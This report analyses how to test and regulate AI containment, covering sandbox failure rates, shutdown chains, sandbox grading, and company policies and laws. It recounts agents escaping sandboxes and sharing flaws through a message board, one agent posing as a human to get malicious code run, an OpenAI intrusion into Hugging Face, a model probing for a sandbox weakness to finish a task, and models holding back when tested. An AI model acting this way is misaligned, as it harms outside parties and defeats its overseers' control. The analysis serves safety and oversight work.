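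*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that a system that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of surviving another period of the same length, if nothing else is known about its failure rate. The same holds for trials. If every value of q is equally likely beforehand, the chance of m more successes after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A barrier that has passed 299 trials therefore has a 50% chance of passing another 299, but only a 23% chance of passing another 1,000.

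These results pose little problem for a limit of 0.1 or 0.01, but a much bigger problem for Design C, which has no upstream safeguards and relies on a sandbox that fails once in a million demands. Testing that rate with three million trials of 72 hours each would take almost 25,000 machine-years. Testers can show that a sandbox is a useful backup, but they can't use trials that long to show that it is reliable enough to work alone.

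### Trials and real demands

All these numbers depend on trials resembling real demands. In a real demand, a model acts against its training at a moment and on a task that nobody chose, whereas in a test someone usually tells it to attack. A model told to attack may try much harder than one that happens to find an opening, in which case the test overstates q. The test may instead understate q if a misaligned model recognises it and holds back.

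Trials can also be too similar to each other. Suppose testers run 29 trials by repeating five scenarios about six times each, and each scenario gives the same result every time. The 29 trials then provide only as much information as five, and five successes support no bound tighter than q ≤ 0.45.

Making a test more realistic can make it more dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave agents internet access during cyber evaluations because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The Indian Express reports that one agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval to run malicious code on a live website. A government minister said the actions failed and that the Institute stopped them quickly.

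AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what the Institute did after pausing its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reconsidered how it designs evaluations and their environments. By 1 October it had finished the first phase and could resume most of its testing. Because it had committed to making changes and not to meeting a measured failure rate, its decision to resume is not evidence of any particular q. The tighter controls may also remove some of the realism that internet access was meant to provide.

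Testers can count only the escapes they notice. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) points out that outside investigators are still finding traces of OpenAI's agents on public websites, and suspects that the known incidents are "just the tip of the iceberg". If testers notice only half of all escapes, 299 trials with no recorded escape support a limit of about 0.02, not 0.01.

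### Flaws, repairs and stronger models

A flaw in a sandbox is present every time the sandbox is used, unlike a fault in a worn valve, which may stick one day and close the next. Until an agent finds the flaw, q largely measures how hard it is to find. Once an agent knows about it, q for that agent is close to 1, however many earlier trials were clean.

Sharing discoveries between agents can greatly increase the expected number of escapes. Suppose each demand gives an agent a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a flaw, and there are 1,000 demands. If no agent learns from earlier ones, the expected number of escapes is one. If agents pass each discovery to all later agents, and nobody notices or repairs the flaw, the expected number is about 368. Such sharing is possible in practice. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes how OpenAI's agents turned part of their test environment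 into a message board and divided up the work.

Repairing a flaw stops an agent from using it again, but it also creates a new system. Suppose a sandbox fails on its 200th trial, and the developer repairs it and runs 99 more trials without a failure. Those 99 trials support q ≤ 0.03 for the repaired version. Supporting q ≤ 0.01 would take 299 trials without a failure, and the 200 trials of the old version don't count towards that total. The repair may also be incomplete. According to Green, OpenAI's staff rebuilt an affected machine in early July but left in it a flaw that had been public knowledge for weeks, and by 19 July agents had administrator access to a research cluster.

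A strict rule would restart the count of trials after every change. A developer that updates its sandbox every week could fit in 29 short trials between updates, but perhaps not 2,995. Some engineers use growth models, which predict future reliability from how quickly testers have been finding and fixing faults. Butler and Finelli examined these models too and found that they still required enormous amounts of testing.

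A new model can make old test results obsolete even if the sandbox hasn't changed. In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes a task that required uploading work to an outside site, which the sandbox was supposed to block. Earlier models gave up on that part. A newer one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and finished the task. If the sandbox had passed many trials with the earlier models, those results would have shown mainly that the models lacked persistence. The sandbox would also have passed a trial of the newer model that ended after 30 minutes.

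The type of sandbox matters too. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded from work with a cyber-capable OpenAI model that an ordinary virtual machine is not enough to hold such an agent, because it contains too much software for the agent to attack. OpenAI gives "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why safety cases for AI are hard to make rigorous. A certificate for a sandbox should therefore name the strongest model that testers used and lapse when the developer wants to put a stronger one inside.

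### Adversarial testing

Developers can avoid part of this problem by testing a sandbox with the model they mean to contain. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports OpenAI's advice to attack sandboxes repeatedly with checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in training) and close any gaps found. OpenAI advises doing the same for every service the model could reach during training. It also recommends a safety analysis beforehand, because developers have to run a new model in the sandbox before they know whether the sandbox will contain it.

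OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes continuous sandbox testing, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries, or contact agents that the system should keep apart from them. The sandboxes run inside virtual machines, and a further perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. A model that escapes its sandbox during a test still has other boundaries to cross, which makes the testing safer.

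But the formula for the number of trials assumes random samples, and a good attacker deliberately searches for the weakest point. If the attacker finds nothing after a long search, that may be better evidence than 29 ordinary trials, but there is no accepted way to convert it into a value of q. If the attacker finds three flaws and the developer repairs them, the sandbox is probably safer, but its q is still unknown.

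A regulator could ask for both a search for flaws and a set of trials. To fix the flaws that a determined agent is likely to find, the developer would first attack and repair the sandbox until a fixed amount of effort, say 10,000 hours by a model at least as capable as the one it is meant to contain, found nothing new. The developer would then freeze the design, and someone else would run 29 or 299 fresh trials to put an upper bound on the failure rate.

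### Attempts, runs and years

A requirement that a sandbox fail "at most one time in 1,000" means very little unless it specifies the unit, such as attempts. In the earlier example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of escape per attempt became 63% over 1,000 independent attempts. Keeping the chance of escape over 1,000 attempts to 10% would require a chance of about 1 in 9,500 per attempt.

Attempts are a poor unit for other reasons as well. The agent decides how many to make, and testers may disagree about where one ends and the next begins. Attempts are also not independent. Repeating the same useless trick 1,000 times is hardly more dangerous than trying it once, but an agent that learns from each failure is more dangerous than the calculation would indicate.

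Years are a natural unit for the aggregate target, because the public cares how often harm happens. They don't suit a limit on q, because the number of escapes in a year also depends on f, how often the earlier safeguards fail, and the test was supposed to exclude f.

The best unit for counting demands is probably the run, meaning everything a model and its copies do from the start of a job to its end. A developer knows how many runs it carries out and can reproduce one in a test with the same tools, time and number of agents. If 1,000 agents work together in one run, their combined efforts count as one demand, because the barrier fails if any of them escapes. For an agent that works for months with no natural end, the regulator could count each fixed period, such as 72 hours, as a run.

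Even a low rate per run can produce several incidents when there are many runs. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. That is about one case in every 47,000 runs.

This figure is also not a value of q, because in most of the runs the agents may never have tried to leave, in which case the barrier faced no demand. Anthropic attributed the three cases to misconfigured test environments, which suggests that the boundary was partly open. Testers using a correctly configured copy of the environment would have missed the problem.

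### Shutdown as a chain

A shutdown works only if someone or something detects the problem, reviews it, decides to stop the system and then stops it. The delays add up, and a failure at any step can defeat the barrier.

Of the steps in a shutdown, the stopping itself has the best-known performance figure. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for halting work on its research computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before producing any output for that job. Once someone cancels the job, the software refuses further requests, whatever the researchers' own code does. The refusal can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to handle the volume of requests.

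The 35 seconds begin when the order arrives, and the September escape shows how long the order can take. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

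The table compares that sequence with a hypothetical one using Control Room. It assumes the same detection and review times, and that staff take the full 30 minutes OpenAI allows them to show an alert is false before they should pause the activity.

| Link | September escape | With Control Room and a 30-minute decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Up to 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Start of review | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
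| Decision | About 147 minutes, including the stop | 30 minutes |
| Stopping | Included above | Up to 35 seconds |
| Total | About 2 hours 45 minutes | About 49 minutes |

In September, the decision and the manual stop took almost 90% of the time. Even in the faster sequence, the decision takes longer than everything else combined. If OpenAI reduced the 35 seconds to zero, as it hopes to, the total would fall by about 1%.

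Whether 49 minutes is fast enough depends on how quickly the harm happens. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the July incident through its newer monitors, and according to Business Today they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped. That was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Even a delay as long as September's would have left more than 27 hours before the break-in, but a harm that takes ten minutes would be over before the alert.

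However, the replay is weak evidence. OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitors, so it may have made them good at recognising that incident in particular. The agents in the recording could not react to the new monitors. It was also a single trial, and one success supports only the claim that the monitors miss no more than 95% of such incidents. The September event was new, so it was a better test of detection, but people know about it partly because the monitor worked, and an escape that the monitor missed might not have been discovered.

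The replay also did not test whether anyone would have acted. Green writes that an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on the message board in late May but did nothing. Staff stepped in only on 4 and 5 July, when the agents' traffic crashed part of the system. Green also dates the agents' first route to the internet to late May, so the 30 minutes in the replay presumably run from a later escape. The detection time would be very different if measured from the first one.

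All of these times come from OpenAI, and Diario TI notes that nobody has independently validated the Control Room figures. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the company has not published how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a stop. The false-alert rate matters because staff who have seen dozens of false alerts may take longer to act on a real one.

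The links also have failure probabilities. Suppose detection works in time in 95% of cases, review in 98%, the decision in 90% and stopping in 99.9%. If each figure already allows for the success of the links before it, then

**q = 1 − (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.999) ≈ 0.16.**

This shutdown system would not meet a limit of 0.1, although its stopping mechanism fails only once in 1,000 orders. A perfect mechanism would lower q by less than 0.001. Raising the decision figure from 90% to 98% would lower q to about 0.09.

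The stopping mechanism is nevertheless the easiest part to test. An operator could order 2,995 harmless jobs to stop and time how long each takes. These trials would resemble real demands unusually closely, because the software makes the same check whatever the model is trying to do. The remaining doubts are about coverage. An engine that somebody starts without Control Room would bypass it, so OpenAI continually searches for such engines. If Control Room goes down, the connected engines refuse all requests, which guards against an outage but can also halt legitimate research. CIOL also points out that a job's ordinary code may keep running after the model has stopped. A program that an agent had already started might therefore continue.

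The human links need a different kind of test. A regulator could ask for drills in which a harmless job behaves like an escape and nobody on duty knows it is a test. Twenty-nine successful drills, spread over nights and weekends, would support a limit of 0.1 for the whole chain. Staff would probably become more alert after the first few, so the results might be somewhat better than the chain's normal performance. The company would also need a safe way to end a drill if the staff did nothing.

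### Grading sandboxes on a common scale

Trials are expensive to repeat for every model and sandbox, so some engineers prefer to grade the design. The March 2026 Agent Sandbox Taxonomy scores a sandbox separately on seven layers: isolation of the computer, resource limits, files, network connections, credentials such as passwords, permitted actions, and records of what the agent did. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes the scale used to rate each layer's strength.

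| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit |
| 1 | The limit works only if the agent's software cooperates |
| 2 | Software enforces the limit from outside the agent's reach, but an operator could reconfigure it |
| 3 | The core of the operating system enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it applies |
| 4 | The protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox |

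The taxonomy also links scores to threats. For example, a sandbox addresses data theft only if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. When a developer combines several products, each layer takes the highest score among them. This rule is fairly cautious because barriers that cover the same route cannot all fail at once more often than the best of them fails. It is no longer cautious if the products cover different routes or if adding one opens a new route.

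An inspector can check many of these properties without getting a model to attack anything, and a new model does not automatically change the score. But the score doesn't measure the probability of failure. The TechRadar article tries to grade OpenAI's July test environment from public information and gives its network layer about 2, which meets the threshold for data theft, yet that layer failed. The article gives the credentials layer 0 or 1, so the environment as a whole would have missed the threshold. OpenAI had disclosed too little to score several other layers confidently.

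The article attributes the escape to a poorly built sandbox and argues that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. That may be true, and Schneier's tester could agree, having doubted only an off-the-shelf virtual machine. But "properly configured" must be defined so that an inspector can check it beforehand. The taxonomy's project has scored 26 products, almost all from documentation rather than hands-on tests, though it supplies a testing tool that could check the scores.

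The article identifies two further gaps in the taxonomy and connects both with the July incident. The taxonomy has no layer for actions taken after containment fails, such as a shutdown or the replacement of stolen credentials. Its records layer covers whether records exist and how well they resist tampering, but not how quickly a warning reaches a person.

Grades could still help a regulator decide how much weight to give to trials. IEC 61508 already limits the reliability that a company may claim for hardware with a weak design, regardless of its calculations. Similarly, a regulator could refuse to credit a sandbox with a q below 0.1 if its network layer scored only 2, even after 2,995 clean trials. The regulator could credit a sandbox with a lower q if an inspector had confirmed that it had no network connection.

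## What AI developers and laws require today

No company policy or law compared here limits how often a last barrier may fail once the earlier safeguards have failed. Most require an overall, non-numerical judgement that the risk is acceptable. Some also set fixed rules for particular safeguards. OpenAI's rules for training its models come closest to a separate requirement for the last barrier.

The comparison covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the European Union, California and New York. It leaves out China's rules and Illinois's SB 315, among others, so it can't rule out such a limit elsewhere.

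### How OpenAI judges overall risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts models by capability. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, the company may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, a standard for which the framework gives no figure. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also meet this standard during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

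OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, contains more of the elements needed for an aggregate risk target. It defines the harm as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. According to the framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model.

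An aggregate target also needs a maximum frequency, which this framework lacks. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI would accept one such incident in 1,000 years or in 100,000. The company instead relies on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", with a safety margin. For example, it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

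The framework also divides loss of control into three tiers of capability. At the highest tier, monitoring cannot reliably detect a model that is evading human control. Such a model has largely defeated an upstream safeguard, so f is likely to be higher. Under a derived requirement, the sandbox or shutdown system would then have to be better. The framework instead calls for whatever mitigations bring the total risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI describes most of this part of the framework as exploratory.

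In its November 2026 post on managing risk from training to deployment, OpenAI says it checks at each stage "whether the combined protections are sufficient" for a model's capabilities and access. It relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and other controls as the model gets wider access.

Adding arithmetic to this reasoning would give a derived requirement for the last barrier. For example, the earlier safeguards might fail once a year for a model in training and once in 10,000 years for a finished one. To meet a target of 10⁻⁵ incidents a year, the last barrier could then fail on at most one demand in 100,000 during training and one in ten afterwards.

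The approach also has the weakness of a derived requirement, because the company requires less of containment as it becomes more confident in alignment. IT之家 reports that once OpenAI's employees start using a model for their own work, they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. A mistaken estimate of f would matter most at that stage, when the model has more access and weaker containment.

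### OpenAI's fixed rules

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also adopted rules that apply regardless of its overall judgement of risk. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes new controls on the networks around riskier research jobs, designed so that a single compromise of a job or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

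This is a structural requirement, similar to the double-contingency principle in nuclear safety, and it guarantees very little about q. Two independent boundaries that each fail half the time satisfy the rule, but an agent gets through both on a quarter of its attempts. The post also does not define a compromise. If both boundaries have the same flaw, one discovery could defeat them, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would count that as one compromise or two. It would count as one under the FAA's definition of a single failure, which includes events that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent.

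A limit on q would need only a little more. For example, OpenAI could require that an agent that already controls its sandbox reach an outside machine in no more than one run in 100. Testers could create that situation by giving the agent control of the sandbox at the start.

#### No live internet during training

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, giving them saved copies of web pages instead. This rule is also structural, because it removes a route to harm without specifying how well the remaining boundary must hold.

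The boundary still allowed some connections for measurements, logs and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When OpenAI set its own agents to attack the system, they found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened the network restrictions. An inspector who had checked only that the design provided no live internet access would have passed the earlier version.

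The rule may also be temporary. Business Standard reports that it will last until OpenAI considers its other safeguards adequate. A structuralist would see this as a serious gap, because the company that benefits from restoring access will also judge when doing so is safe.

A stricter rule would physically separate the data centres from the internet. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that research teams would have to work on site at data centres around the world. He doubted the extra security would be worth it. This is the usual complaint about fixed requirements, but nobody has published the figures needed to check it.

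The same article quotes OpenAI as saying it "must always be able to prevent" a frontier model from gaining "unauthorised, arbitrary access" to the live internet. Taken literally, this is a separate requirement of q = 0, stricter than any regulator has set for a containment building. No test could confirm it, since even 2,995 trials without an escape support only an upper limit of 0.001 on q. The word "arbitrary" is also open to interpretation. For example, OpenAI could argue that the limited access a model gained in September through a misconfigured network service was not arbitrary.

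OpenAI's account of its tests suggests a more practical standard. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company reported that its attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This result covers the sandbox and the monitors together. Suppose agents escape in 20% of runs and the monitors catch 95% of the escapes. Only 1% of runs then end in an unnoticed escape. But if the monitors have already missed something and the sandbox has to contain the agents, the relevant figure is at least 20%, which would fail a limit of 0.1 (10%).

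OpenAI has made such large-scale attacks part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training may proceed. Developers who follow this rule have to search hard for weaknesses, but OpenAI's statement gives no maximum failure rate for the sandbox.

#### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alert

The August post contains one definite number for shutdown, which is 30 minutes. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within that time that the alert is false.

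This separate requirement limits how long one step may take, but not how often the monitor may miss an escape or staff may fail to act. The post also gives a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert after the monitoring system flags something worrying. The company could meet both figures and still let an hour pass before it started to stop the model.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the model use that it monitors. For models at or above a stated capability, the company requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. It extended the requirement to every use with tools for Astra, a model that it thought might have critical cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the capability threshold needs the monitor regardless of any calculation of total risk.

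OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September also call for a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by a set deadline, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. This covers staff who are asleep or away from their desks, but not someone who acknowledges the alert and then hesitates, so the 30-minute rule would still depend on people.

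### Who checks OpenAI's decisions

The September guidelines call for a structured safety document before any frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues. According to 卜, the document has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissenting report. The people running the training must respond to it.

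Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the document, and each can veto the run. The company must have a plan to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw.

These rules address the chance that the safety argument is wrong, which an estimate of f usually leaves out. For instance, a dissenter might notice that the monitor and the sandbox share a weakness. But the dissenter and the people with vetoes all work for the company. To improve the incentives, the guidelines hold the leader in charge of a run directly accountable for its safety case, including in performance reviews.

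The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. The guidelines also propose a threshold that would block progress if a model recognises too often that it is being tested. This threshold would protect the evidence behind estimates of f, but it has no direct bearing on the last barrier. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a wider rule for research, which requires an approved safety case for any job in which a model acts as an agent.

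Outsiders have begun to check some of this work. In November OpenAI brought in four organisations, and ITPro lists their assignments. Apollo Research will look for models that subvert their developers' intentions and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models as they train.

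None of these assignments tests the sandbox, so most of the outside scrutiny will be of f, although an outsider can usually check a sandbox more easily than a model's intentions. METR's work on monitoring should help with one part of q, because a shutdown system can act only after someone detects a problem. Apollo's team of six will have four months. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

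### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces published safety policies back to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI link safeguards to a model's capabilities and leave the final decision to judgement.

*All the lab's AI safety plans* compares the three companies' policies as they stood in 2025. For models that might pursue their own goals, Anthropic planned to write an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. The most serious cases would go to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the board's members. The affirmative case was a form of safety case for the total risk, but the policy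 gave no figure for what counted as acceptable.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version relies on published plans for future safeguards and on regular risk reports, and it drops an earlier promise to pause development whenever adequate safeguards were missing. This matters for any requirement on a last barrier, because the requirement is only a goal if the developer carries on after failing it.

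The company can still choose to be cautious. According to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*, Anthropic has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models. It delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", test results that suggest a model is close to a dangerous capability. When a model reaches one, the company writes a response plan, which internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve. The plan can include strong containment, but approving a plan without it would not necessarily break the policy. The policy is therefore closer to the rationalist view than to the structuralist one.

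### Laws in Europe

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to have something like a last barrier. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Their design must allow a person to bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

The article requires a safeguard but not proof that it reaches a stated level of performance. It sets no maximum time for the halt and no permitted failure rate. Another article of the Act requires the provider to judge the system's overall remaining risk acceptable. The law therefore combines an overall test with a rule about one safeguard. American nuclear regulators did the same for new reactors, but they set numerical targets.

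The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so Article 14 would not have required a stop button for a model still in training.

General-purpose models fall under different rules, and companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show they comply. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must define risk tiers, mainly by capability, and explain how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must allow a safety margin and must not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable.

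Signatories must therefore show that they meet a required level, but that level applies to total risk, and each company largely sets its own. A developer could include a strict limit on q among its criteria. OpenAI, whose governance framework also serves as the public summary of its approach under the Code, chose capability tiers and a holistic judgement. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can question that choice but has no fixed figure to compare it with.

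### Laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and respond to serious incidents. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

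A developer's basic duty is to describe its safeguards, but it must also follow what it has published, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties if it doesn't. A company that promised in its framework to keep q below 0.1 would therefore make that voluntary figure enforceable. The law gives companies little reason to do this, because a competitor that promised only "appropriate" safeguards would take on much less legal risk.

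An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, went further. Before training a model above a certain size, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This requirement for a last barrier would have applied whatever the estimated risk. The bill didn't specify how quickly the shutdown had to happen or how often it could fail. It would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might itself create hazards by disrupting critical infrastructure.

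The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that a kill switch would harm open models, because people would hesitate to build on a program that someone might later turn off. The final text limited the shutdown requirement to training and to copies the developer controlled. This protected open release, but it also meant that a developer could comply even if its shutdown system did not reach stolen or openly released copies.

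Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, while smaller models might be just as dangerous. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security. Because his objection was about which systems the law should cover, it would apply equally to a numerical limit on q that covered only models above a certain size.

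New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, an overall judgement with no numerical limit. The amended law is closer to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They must describe their safeguards but need not show that a sandbox or shutdown system meets any stated standard.

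Some members of Congress want to revive the idea of a mandatory shutdown system. An August 2026 article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website reports that lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents at several AI companies. Like SB 1047, such a law could require a last barrier without specifying how well it must perform.

The table sorts these requirements by kind. Where a document mixes several kinds, the table gives the main ones.

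| Document | Kind | Any number | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Overall judgement | None for risk or q | Safety Advisory Group, leadership, board committee |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Overall judgement | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, but no frequency | OpenAI, with advice from outside experts |
| OpenAI, August rules | Structural; separate requirement for speed of decision | 30 minutes to dismiss an alert | Safety, security and research teams |
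| OpenAI, September guidelines | Overall judgement; structural | None for q | Dissenting colleague, leaders with vetoes, auditors |
| OpenAI, November policy | Overall judgement; structural ban on live internet in training | None for q | Safety Advisory Group, board committee |
| Anthropic, policy of February 2026 | Overall judgement | None for q | Mainly Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, safety framework | Overall judgement | None for q | Internal safety councils |
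| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Structural | None | Usually the provider, then national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Overall judgement | None for q | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Duty to describe | 50 deaths or $1 billion, but no frequency | Attorney General |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Structural | None for speed or q | Outside auditor, Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | Duty to describe | 72 hours to report an incident | State authorities |

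No document in the table sets a numerical aggregate target that specifies both a harm and a maximum frequency. A regulator therefore can't use a derived requirement either, because calculating T/f requires a value for T. The nuclear argument was about whether to add a limit on containment to existing limits on total risk, but AI developers and lawmakers have so far set no numerical limit of either kind.

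### Safety cases without a safety standard

Many of these policies depend on some kind of safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) proposes rethinking the foundations of such arguments for frontier AI.

AI companies have arguably borrowed the form of a safety case without much of its rigour. One difficulty is that the word "acceptably" leaves open how much risk is allowed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which helped bring safety cases into AI, uses "the system is safe enough" to mean the same as "the system does not pose unacceptable risk". In the process industry, the standard comes first, and the company then has to show that its valve or alarm is reliable enough to meet it. An AI developer can instead examine its safeguards first and then decide that whatever they achieve is enough.

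The evidence is also weaker, because developers have no failure records for sandboxes comparable to the records for pumps and valves, and attacking a sandbox doesn't give them a value of q. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, so the company and its critics partly agree on this point.

A written argument still has some value without the numbers, because a colleague who disagrees can challenge its specific claims. OpenAI also undertakes to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. If one of those conditions is a model more capable than the one used in testing, staff will know when the argument no longer holds, which they could not learn from an informal decision that the model seemed safe.

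A tidy document may persuade readers more than the evidence justifies. A numerical limit on q would help a little, because the developer would have to state what result counts as failure. But the limit would not supply the missing evidence, and a developer could satisfy it with a number that nobody outside the company could check.

### Proposals for shared thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommended risk thresholds, and Jackson and colleagues reported a proposal that includes firm guarantees. Both would go further than today's policies, but neither includes an agreed number for the last barrier.

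A proposal from OpenAI is closer to a minimum standard for a safeguard. In an essay of 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress and on how much monitoring must improve before anyone crosses each threshold. OpenAI took up the proposal eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. The post proposes limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

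OpenAI's proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build models above a threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This works as a separate requirement, since a company with a low estimate of total risk would still have to meet the monitoring standard. The level of that standard has not yet been agreed.

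OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other evaluations, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values from different companies are hard to compare, and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The article adds that outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

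The second problem is the most serious for a last barrier. A model that has learned to reason for longer might become much better at escaping a sandbox while its perplexity stayed the same. Its q would rise, but the model would not cross any threshold unless the other evaluations caught the change.

The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. OpenAI argues that common standards would let a company take precautions without falling behind its rivals, citing the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September. In a policy post earlier that month, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities and for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

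Even if the first threshold were mandatory, it would apply to monitoring, which on many paths is a safeguard before the last barrier. A developer could meet the threshold with an excellent monitor and an untested sandbox.
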